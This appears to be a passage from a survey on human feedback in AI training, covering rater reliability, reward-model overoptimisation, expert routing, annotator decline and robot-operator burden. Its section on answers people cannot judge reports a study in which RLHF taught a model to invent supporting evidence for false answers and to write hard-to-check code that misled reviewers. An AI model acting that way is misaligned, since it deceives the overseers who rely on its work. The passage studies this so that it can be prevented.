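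This approach works less well when ordinary annotators hardly agree. In Chi and colleagues' study, a single ordinary rater's judgments of endorsement had a reliability of only 0.08, where 1 is perfect. With so many split votes, nearly everything would go to the experts, who also had trouble. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.40 on endorsement, compared with 0.80 on soothing. Training helped them notice endorsement but didn't make clear what counted as endorsement.

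Language models may now be a better replacement for crowdworkers than experts are. In *Observational Equivalence*, language models agreed with the original human coders more than crowdworkers did, although all of them had the same written rules. Chi and colleagues' AI judges also matched the experts' average more closely than ordinary raters did.

Experts disagree most on questions that depend on professional philosophy. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated 360 responses on eight qualities after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.4 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed strongly on some of the most dangerous topics, including suicide and hallucinations, and least on ADHD.

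Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on whether they made the limits of AI clear, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. The stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which reflects neither standard.

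Jafari and colleagues call this irreducible disagreement about values, but part of it comes from asking two questions as one. The psychiatrists would presumably agree on whether a response contains an explicit reminder, which anyone can check, but they would still disagree about whether it should contain one. Asking these separately would give the developer reliable labels for the first question and leave the second as a policy decision. The low ICCs may also partly reflect how similar the responses were, since ICC tends to be low when raters give nearly every response the same score, such as a 2.

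A larger panel can make expert ratings more stable. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In Jafari and colleagues' pooled ratings, the reliability of a single rater, r, was 0.269. Averaging three raters therefore gives a reliability of 0.53, and averaging ten would give about 0.79. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern for simulated counselling sessions that 8 to 10 experts rated. On four of its five scales, reliability was 0.20–0.26 for a single expert and 0.79–0.84 for the average. A reliable average means that another panel of similar experts would probably rank the sessions similarly. It doesn't resolve disagreements between the experts or expose a bias that most of the profession shares.

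The fifth scale measured how well the counsellor dealt with a client's resistance to change, but the simulated clients hardly resisted. Its reliability was 0.03 for a single expert and only 0.30 for the experts' average. Using more experts, or better ones, can't make up for cases that don't show the behaviour being judged.

Experts help most when a judgement depends on knowing a fact or noticing a behaviour that untrained people overlook. Before sending experts only the examples that annotators disagree on, a developer should have them check a random sample of the unanimous ones, because a mistake that every annotator made wouldn't show up as disagreement. If the experts keep disagreeing after the question has been made specific, the developer has to choose a policy, and hiring another expert won't make that choice easier.

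## When does human feedback lose its value?

Correct feedback can still be a waste of money. The model may no longer make the mistakes the feedback describes, or training may have optimized a learned reward so far that it no longer reflects what people want. The model's answers may have become too hard for people to judge. Or another model or a simple program could have given the same feedback for much less.

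### The model moves on

Critiques, like labels, go out of date as the model changes, because a comment helps only if the current model can act on it. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) tried to keep critiques up to date with Bi-NAC, which trains the model that writes the critiques (the critic) alongside the model that solves the problems (the solver). The critic earns a reward when the solver's revised answer is correct, so it has to adapt its comments to what the solver can use.

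The table shows results for models with one billion parameters on a set of mathematics problems. An AI judge rated how usable the critiques were.

| Critic | Solver | Correct after one revision | Rating of critiques, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 35.4% | 2.1 |
| The same general advice every time | Trained | 39.6% | 2.1 |
| Trained | Untrained | 38.0% | 3.0 |
| Trained, ignoring how the solver will adapt | Trained | 41.8% | 3.6 |
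| Trained, allowing for how the solver will adapt | Trained | 46.6% | 4.2 |

Training the critic and the solver together worked best. On programming problems, this raised accuracy during training by about 40 percentage points, while fixed feedback raised it by about 10 before accuracy levelled off.

This is weaker evidence about outdated feedback than it looks, because the fixed feedback in the table was an instruction along the lines of "think carefully", which never suited the solver. A better test would be to train a good critic, freeze it halfway and measure how quickly its comments stop helping. The critics were also models, not people. An expert who reviews new answers every week will adapt without any special method, but a stored collection of the expert's old critiques won't.

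*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a simple remedy. A critic critiques the current model's answers, and the model revises each answer in response. A critique goes into the training data only if the revision is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. The relevance check removes vague critiques that were followed by a correct revision only by luck. Developers could filter human critiques in the same way wherever they can check the final answer.

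### Praise that depends on recent behaviour

People's standards change as the learner improves. Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback over time, but tiredness could explain that. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) looked for a switch from praise to punishment for the same action, which tiredness couldn't easily explain.

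In one experiment, online workers were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog crossed the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every group saw the dog take the safe detour. Participants rated the dog's first step on a scale from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

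| What the dog had done before | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Taken the safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People stop praising an action once the learner has mastered it. An algorithm that treats ratings as a fixed measure of quality may then wrongly lower its estimate of the action's value and unlearn it.

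MacGlashan and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called COACH, treats each rating as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected future reward after action a in situation s, and V is the expected future reward from the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 1, the detour 2 and the best route 3. The detour's advantage, Q − V, is then 2 − 1 = +1 for a dog that always crosses the green squares, and 2 − 3 = −1 for a dog that always takes the best route.

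The formula doesn't perfectly match how people rate behaviour. Under it, a dog that always takes the detour should get a rating of 0 for doing so again, but participants gave it −18.3 on average, so they seem to have punished a lack of progress too. COACH still taught a real robot five behaviours. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later found that COACH can settle on poor behaviour under three kinds of feedback, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

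A rating of "good" from six months ago may have meant "better than the model's usual answers at the time", so developers who reuse old ratings should record which version of the model each one refers to. Preference labels should be less affected, because the person compares two answers with each other rather than with the model's earlier answers.

### When training pushes the reward too far

In RLHF, the policy can also learn to produce answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. A reward model is most accurate on answers like the ones people labelled, but training favours whatever answers get the highest predicted scores. These include both excellent answers and answers whose scores are much too high. Over-optimisation occurs when predicted scores keep rising while real quality falls.

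Random errors in the reward model aren't enough to make quality fall as the predicted score rises. If true quality and random error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, about half of any gain in the score is real, so quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from familiar answers. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones tend to be better, and then give its highest scores to pages of padding.

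Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained other reward models on these labels, trained a policy to score highly on those models, and used the original model to measure real quality.

One way of pushing is best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. Real quality then followed the curve

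R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in quality, α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the chosen answers are from the policy's usual ones. More precisely, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

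| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reward model's score for its top-ranked answer rises with each row, so somebody watching only that score would think that 60,000 answers were best. Gao and colleagues proposed the curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve has log d in place of d inside the brackets.

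Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

More labels postpone the decline, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly in proportion to

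√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons people have made and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two sets the limit. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9 and the logarithm of a million is 13.8, so a thousand times as many comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. If K is already larger than log M, further optimisation has nothing left to learn from the labels and risks making the policy worse.

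Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with up to 300,000 comparisons from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and it explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. Their proof assumes that someone picks all the pairs of answers without knowing anything about the answers' quality. It therefore applies to buying labels in one large batch, and collecting them in rounds might work better.

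### What fresh labels can repair

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested collecting feedback over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a simulated judge compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

When the reward model trained only on the first round of labels, real quality collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, quality no longer collapsed, even when the reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 labels. Both reward models had the same number of labels, so the improvement should come from the labels being more recent.

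Training on the labels from all four rounds worked even better, so the old labels still had some value. One reason is that a larger dataset makes a better reward model. Another is that the policy restarted from the original model in every round, so the reward model had to be accurate on early answers as well as late ones.

Fresh labels helped less when a policy was already over-optimised. When the researchers continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting, it usually failed to recover. Improvements also levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so larger models may need a different number of rounds.

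These experiments all used a simulated judge whose standards stayed the same no matter how persuasive the answers became. Persuasive answers can also mislead human judges, and then fresh labels from them don't help.

### Answers that people can't judge

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check a model's work before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, while the model argued for one of them. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers.

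| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

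The model's work hardly became more correct in any of these cases. In the reading task, the model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people look for. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the reviewers wrote.

If reviewers' mistakes in the programming task were random, each verdict would contain about 0.10 bits of information at the error rate from before RLHF and about 0.005 bits at the later rate. Developers would then need roughly 20 times as many verdicts to learn the same amount. The mistakes also weren't random, because reviewers were more likely to approve the model's most convincing errors. Buying new labels from the same hurried reviewers would reinforce those errors.

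The programming result depends partly on the reward that Wen and colleagues chose. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests because reviewers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward imitates a hurried reviewer fairly well, but a developer with a thorough set of tests would not use it. The models had only seven billion parameters, and reviewers with more time would have caught more errors. But a stronger model can produce work that is hard to check even in a whole day, so giving reviewers more time is only a partial remedy.

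### When an AI helps the reviewer

Another remedy is to give the reviewer an AI assistant, but people may then copy its mistakes. In a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw a model's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people without help on the cases the model got wrong. Also showing the model's confidence did not prevent this.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for questions on which the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But it rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by only 5.3 points where the model was wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. The assistance mostly taught people to agree with the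 model, and feedback that only agrees with the model adds nothing to training.

The same study split questions into parts and asked people about the parts the model was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 points on questions that needed a web search. It made no difference to detecting deception, perhaps because the parts covered a conversation's topic rather than whether someone in it was lying.

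Scientific peer review shows similar problems on more open-ended work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants at a large AI conference credited AI reviews with finding technical errors that human reviewers had missed. They also complained that the AI reviews contained nitpicks and misreadings of the papers, and warned that the reviews could mislead decision-makers. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated work using AI-written critiques gave scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The scores may be so close because the critiques anchored the raters' judgment, but four scores can't show much. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that user studies still need to test whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on.

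Two AI assistants that disagree may be safer than one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements about unfamiliar science and technology, each making three short arguments. People chose between the statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

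This is encouraging, but random guessing would get 50%. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups probably had 92 and 80 people, and at that size the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Groups that combined their judgments by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate improved accuracy less reliably when an AI was the judge. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Even before the debate, both models were far more accurate than the human judges, which raises the question of whether human judges are worth paying for.

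### When something cheaper will do

Human verdicts have little value when a program can check the answer, such as by running tests on a model's code. But automatic checks often give a weak signal, because they usually report only success or failure at the end.

A common training method has the model try each problem several times and learn from the differences in reward between the attempts, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Singh and colleagues measured how often this happens. With a small model on programming problems, 83% of attempts failed, and 74% of groups of four attempts gave no signal. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failing, all four would fail in only about 47% of groups (0.83⁴ ≈ 0.47). The actual figure was higher because failures were concentrated on the hardest problems, where a human correction or critique should be worth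 most.

AI judges can assess work that no program can check, and they rarely cost more than people. In the study of comments about immigration, GPT-5.2's labels cost less than a tenth as much as the crowdworkers' and produced a better classifier. AI judges may also help with over-optimisation. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that ordinary reward models trained on human preferences are easy to exploit and do badly on unfamiliar answers. Strong language models that reason before they judge do better on such answers, even without extra training. They cost more to run, but developers can save them for cases where the reward model is unsure.

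AI judges are still sensitive to how developers word their instructions, and they have their own biases. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) adds that the cases that are hard for an AI judge are often the ones that matter most when a company adapts a model to its own needs. A general-purpose judge's judgments may not reflect what the company wants then.

### Choosing who answers each question

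Active learning usually assumes a single expert who is always right, always answers, and always charges the same. Donmez and Carbonell (2008) dropped these assumptions in *Proactive learning*. Their method jointly chooses which question to ask and who should answer it, to get the most value from a fixed budget.

The table gives an invented example, using the information in a label with random errors as the measure of value.

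| Who answers | Price | Error rate, ordinary case | Bits per dollar | Error rate, hard case | Bits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | $0.05 | 10% | 10.6 | 50% | 0 |
| Crowdworker | $0.50 | 15% | 0.78 | 45% | 0.014 |
| Expert | $10 | 3% | 0.081 | 15% | 0.039 |

The AI judge is by far the best value for money on ordinary cases, but the expert is the best value on hard ones, even though the expert costs 200 times as much. To choose between them, the developer has to know which cases are hard and how often each judge gets them wrong.

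Learning when to pass a case to an expert can itself be expensive, because the usual training method asks every expert about every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo and Mohri, 2025) describes algorithms that ask only some of the experts about each one. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system in which the penalty for passing a case to an expert depends on how busy the experts are. The system learns how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, but it gets feedback only on the cases it passes to experts, so if it never passes on a confident answer, it can't discover that the model is wrong in cases where it is confident.

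RLTHF sends people the preference labels that an AI probably got wrong:

1. A language model labels every pair of answers.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and scores both answers in each pair.
3. The system subtracts the score of the rejected answer from the score of the preferred one.
4. A large positive gap suggests that the label is right, so the system keeps it. A large negative gap suggests that the label is backwards, so the system reverses it.
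5. People label pairs from the doubtful region in between.
6. The reward model trains again on the improved labels, and the cycle repeats.

On two standard datasets, this approach matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. Models trained on the resulting labels did better than models trained entirely on human labels. The human labels in one of the datasets, HH-RLHF, are known to be noisy, so leaving out some of that noise may explain the improvement.

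If the AI judge makes the same mistake consistently, the reward model learns to repeat it and gives the mislabeled pairs large positive gaps, so the method never shows them to people.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the online retailer Wayfair that decides whether a photograph can be a product's main image. A small network predicts the chances that a quick model will be right, that a slower reasoning model will be right, and that both will fail. If both will probably fail, or neither is likely enough to succeed, the system sends the photograph to a person. Otherwise, the quick model handles it unless the expected gain in accuracy justifies the cost of the reasoning model.

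| Method | Cases sent to people | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick model only | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Reasoning model only | None | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Reasoning model, with random cases sent to people (calculated) | 21.7% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Routing by the models' stated confidence | 20.0% | 82.0% | 77.5% |
| Lyu and colleagues' router | 21.7% | 82.8% | 78.0% |

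Lyu and colleagues count every case that goes to a person as correct. Sending people a random fifth of the cases would therefore have produced about half of the 13.5-point gain over the reasoning model, and the other half came from choosing the cases well. The new router was hardly more accurate than simple confidence routing, although it used less computation. It also needed 6,550 labelled examples for training, and Lyu and colleagues warn that early labels can quickly go out of date when a company refines its rules, which can happen even if the model never changes.

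Xu, Dahmani and colleagues got a much less favourable result from confidence-based routing. On 952 test questions on varied subjects, GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the best combination of model and people was right 69.3% of the time. On 8.9% of the questions, the model was wrong and people were right, so perfect routing would have reached about 78%. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence hardly helped identify those questions.

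The two studies differ mainly in who gives the feedback. At Wayfair, trained reviewers define the correct answer, so a hard case is always worth sending to them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used members of the public, who were right on only 28.4% of the questions that the model found hardest. Sending people the cases the model is least certain about helps only if they do better than the model on those cases.

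### Where human judgment still adds most

Ordinary people no longer add much on questions with a definite answer. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' study, the majority vote of ordinary people beat GPT-5-mini on only one of nine sets of questions, a test of detecting deception, and only by one question out of 60. People could correct GPT-5-mini on 8.9% of questions, but that share is probably smaller for the best models of late 2026, which are far stronger.

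Experts are likely to add more on open-ended work, where a result can look finished and still have a basic flaw. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Three reviewers with doctoral-level expertise rated 280 pieces of research without knowing how much human control each had involved. They judged whether each study was feasible, whether its design could support its causal claims, and whether its output was consistent. Agreement between them averaged a kappa of 0.67, so experts can agree fairly well about open-ended work when they have specific criteria.

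The way the study counts failures favours human oversight, because it counts a success when a supervising researcher finds a design flaw and refuses to approve the work. That makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research from being published, but a supervisor who rejected everything would get a perfect score. A fairer measure would also count the good studies that supervisors stopped.

People also have information that models lack. A company's own specialists may be the only ones allowed to see its data, as Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues point out, and they know what the company wants from the model. When both of Wayfair's models fail on a photograph, the cause is sometimes an ambiguous rule. More reasoning can't tell a model what the rule should mean if the company hasn't decided. The reviewer's answer labels the photograph and can also show the company which rule to rewrite.

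Finally, developers need some human labels to check whether the cheaper judges are right. These labels should include cases on which the AI judge is confident, because routing by uncertainty never sends those to people. RLTHF includes a small check of this kind, in which people review fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, taken from those the AI most likely labelled correctly. For a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 labels. If people found no errors in 100 labels chosen at random from that group, the developer could be about 95% sure that the group's error rate was below 3%.

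## Why does careful feedback decline, and what sustains it?

Human feedback is worth collecting only while people judge carefully, and they often stop, for reasons that depend on their role. Paid annotators judge hundreds of similar items. Robot operators watch a machine that requires their help only some of the time. Chatbot users have their own work to finish, and explaining a mistake delays it.

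### Annotators who agree less each week

Annotation projects usually report one agreement figure for a whole dataset, which can hide a steep decline as the work goes on. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the time of every label as three students, all native speakers of Setswana, sorted 3,565 tweets by sentiment. After a short training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels.

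Overall agreement was 0.76, which is excellent on the usual scale for this statistic, but it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, those scores mean that two students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at the start and 68% at the end.

Harder tweets don't seem to explain the decline, because agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly it was in Setswana. Hurrying doesn't explain it either. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

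The researchers suspect that the students went onto autopilot. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the trend was clear for two of the three students. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The final labels were about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If each label had nothing to do with the one before, that mix would give an average run of

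1 / (1 − (0.15² + 0.42² + 0.43²)) = 1.6

Perfectly attentive people labeling a batch of 10% positive, 35% negative and 55% neutral tweets would give the same label about 1.8 times in a row on average. Longer runs are worth investigating, but a manager should first check whether the mix of cases has changed.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet:

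| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Randolph's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Agreement dropped sharply when two labels were more than a minute apart, then stayed level for gaps of up to a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in similar ways, but people's standards are unlikely to drift within minutes. The students labeled the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, so they must have been working at the same pace, perhaps in the same room. The software hid their labels from each other but couldn't stop them from talking. If they did talk, agreement reached 0.98 partly because their labels weren't independent.

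The long gaps also came mostly in the later batches, which overlapped with tests and the end of the semester. The seventh batch took a month. The study had three people and no correct answers to compare against, so it can't show whether tiredness or scheduling caused the decline, or whether accuracy fell along with agreement. The decline is probably not a fluke, since agreement also fell from batch to batch in an earlier project the researchers cite, on tweets in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá.

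### Raters who drift together

Falling agreement among raters is at least a visible sign that their feedback is getting worse. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider a worse case, in which stressful conditions shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, so the raters still agree with each other.

They replace the single score that the Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer with a score that depends on the rater's state, meaning their mood, attention and self-control at the time. The reward model then learns from an average over all the states in which people gave labels:

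P(A preferred to B) = average over states s of exp(a_s) / (exp(a_s) + exp(b_s))

Suppose rested raters prefer a careful answer to a soothing one 70% of the time, and strained raters prefer it only 40% of the time. If strained raters supply 10% of the labels, the careful answer wins 67% of comparisons. If they supply 80%, it wins 46%, and the reward model learns to score the soothing answer higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the 46% estimate more precise. Training a policy on this reward model could exaggerate the preference for soothing answers.

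If raters' moods instead varied independently around their normal standard, the effects would mostly average out. Shared conditions also make raters' errors correlated, so n raters provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine.

None of this shows that rater state has biased a real model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study. Testing some of the predictions requires data that only AI companies have. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less from people who rank chatbot answers. The strain could carry over if the same workers do both jobs.

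The proposed audit checks a model's answers for an intense emotional style, using features such as how early and how strongly an answer validates the user's feelings. Such a style could just as easily come from well-rested raters who like validation, so finding it wouldn't show that fatigue was the cause. A more direct test would give raters some of the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift, in random order, and check whether their choices move in the same direction.

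### Contractors who hand the work to a chatbot

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They read a real user's prompt or whole conversation, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several possible replies. One aim is to make ChatGPT less flattering. Each task requires fresh attention, and contractors can do many in a row.

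The following week, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost this kind of work for using AI to do it. One said, "I just needed a little boost and turned to AI to help me," and another said that people get caught all the time. Mercor, which supplies contractors, confirmed that it bans the practice and removes people who do it. The projects can involve more than 10,000 people, but the article relies on leaked documents and a few anonymous contractors, and it gives no figure for how common the practice is.

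Other contractors check the work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast completion. Their instructions are to judge the overall pattern, to avoid AI-detection software because it is unreliable, and not to reveal what made them suspicious. These methods work best on written critiques. Contractors who use AI only for ratings or for choosing between two answers are much harder to catch, because there is no wording to check.

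Hidden AI use undermines the main reason for asking several people. If 20% of contractors secretly ask the same chatbot, about 10% of three-person votes include at least two of them. If the chatbot gives them the same answer, that answer wins the vote. Raters also agree more often, so the data look better. The developer pays a person's wage for a label that a model could have supplied for a few cents. If the developer then uses these labels to check its AI judges, the check is partly circular.

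Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, given how many other people were rating. Suppose careful raters prefer answer A 80% of the time. If 10% of raters choose at random, A's share falls to 77%. If the same 10% always choose the answer they think is worse, it falls to 74%, which is twice the drop but still leaves A well ahead.

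### The operator's burden

A person who supervises a robot has to stay alert even when nothing is going wrong, which people are bad at. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a clock-like dial for two hours and reported when the hand occasionally made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour.

Robot training adds frequent manual work to the watching. With HIL-SERL, the system that combines human takeovers with trial and error, people controlled the robot for 34.3% of all steps in tests by Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*. Their system hands most of these takeovers to a learned controller. It estimates how close the robot is to finishing, as a value V between 0 and 1, and calculates a risk from recent progress:

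risk = (1 − V) × sum over recent steps of (expected progress − actual progress)

Suppose the robot is expected to progress by 0.02 per step and has been stuck for ten steps, a shortfall of 0.2. Ignoring the lower weight given to older steps, the risk is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 if the robot is 40% of the way through the task, and only 0.02 if it is 90% of the way through. When the risk gets too high, the controller finds the most similar situation in a memory of past interventions and steers towards a good position that the robot reached later in that attempt.

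This is a sensible trigger, because Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people also tend to take over once progress stalls. It also means one human rescue can help with many later failures of the same kind. The controller is less reliable with failures that aren't in its memory.

Across five tasks, the share of steps controlled by humans fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, a relative drop of 57%. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, a relative improvement of 8.6%, but seven more successes in 100 trials could easily be chance. The drop in human control is more convincing because it is so large and comes from three training runs per task.

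Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the operator entirely, citing fatigue, inconsistent reaction times and labour costs. Their system, AutoSERL, described in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, starts from one human demonstration. As the robot practises, a window of target positions moves along the demonstrated path. If the robot strays more than 2 cm from the nearest position in the window, the system returns it to that position, unless the position is behind the robot. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

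The help stops permanently once the robot completes a task with fewer than ten interventions. Without this cut-off, performance on a drawer-opening task peaked and then declined as the robot came to depend on corrections.

AutoSERL reached 50 successes out of 50 on all six tasks. It took no longer than HIL-SERL to learn five of them, and half as long to learn to hang up a spoon (35 minutes compared with 70). But the starting positions never varied in this comparison, which favours a method that follows one path. People still had to mark each attempt as a success or failure.

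Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, tested both systems again, on a partly different set of tasks, alongside a new version of UniIntervene:

| Method | Success, first test | Human-controlled steps, first test | Success, second test | Human-controlled steps, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | – | – | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
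| UniIntervene++ | – | – | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL could no longer work without human help, because a single demonstration doesn't show how to recover from mistakes the demonstrator didn't make. In one attempt to move a ring, the gripper closed without catching it. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path but never reopened the gripper, so the robot continued without the ring.

UniIntervene again reduced human control by more than half, but its success rate was the same as HIL-SERL's. The new version chooses between the robot's own policy, a return to a demonstrated path, and a program that plans the task as a series of movements and grips. It occasionally withholds the automated help to see what the robot can do alone. On the ring task, the robot's own share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it learned. Lin and colleagues tested the program's importance by removing it on two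 tasks, and the success rate was zero on both, so some human effort has presumably moved from takeovers to preparing the program.

The amount of human control in these tests also depends on the operator, who decides when to step in. With HIL-SERL on the whiteboard-wiping task, people controlled 30.5% of steps in the first test and 63.1% in the second, although the same research group ran both.

Fewer takeovers may not make the job less tiring. At 0.8% of steps, a person controls the robot for about 28 seconds in an hour of training. If the same person still has to prevent collisions, they spend the remaining 59 and a half minutes watching for a rare event, a task similar to the one in Mackworth's experiment. None of the three robot papers measured how long people had to watch, how tired they became or what they missed. Fewer takeovers save labour only if the operator can safely look away,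 for instance because the robot stops and calls for help.

### Why users explain so little

Chatbot users see more of a model's mistakes than any paid reviewer, but they seldom describe them. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained feedback, much of it as brief as "wrong".

They drew four properties of good feedback from research on education. It refers to the goal, specifies what to change, is clearly expressed, and continues as the work develops. They then interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex tasks, and found four barriers to giving it:

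| Barrier | What the chatbot does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
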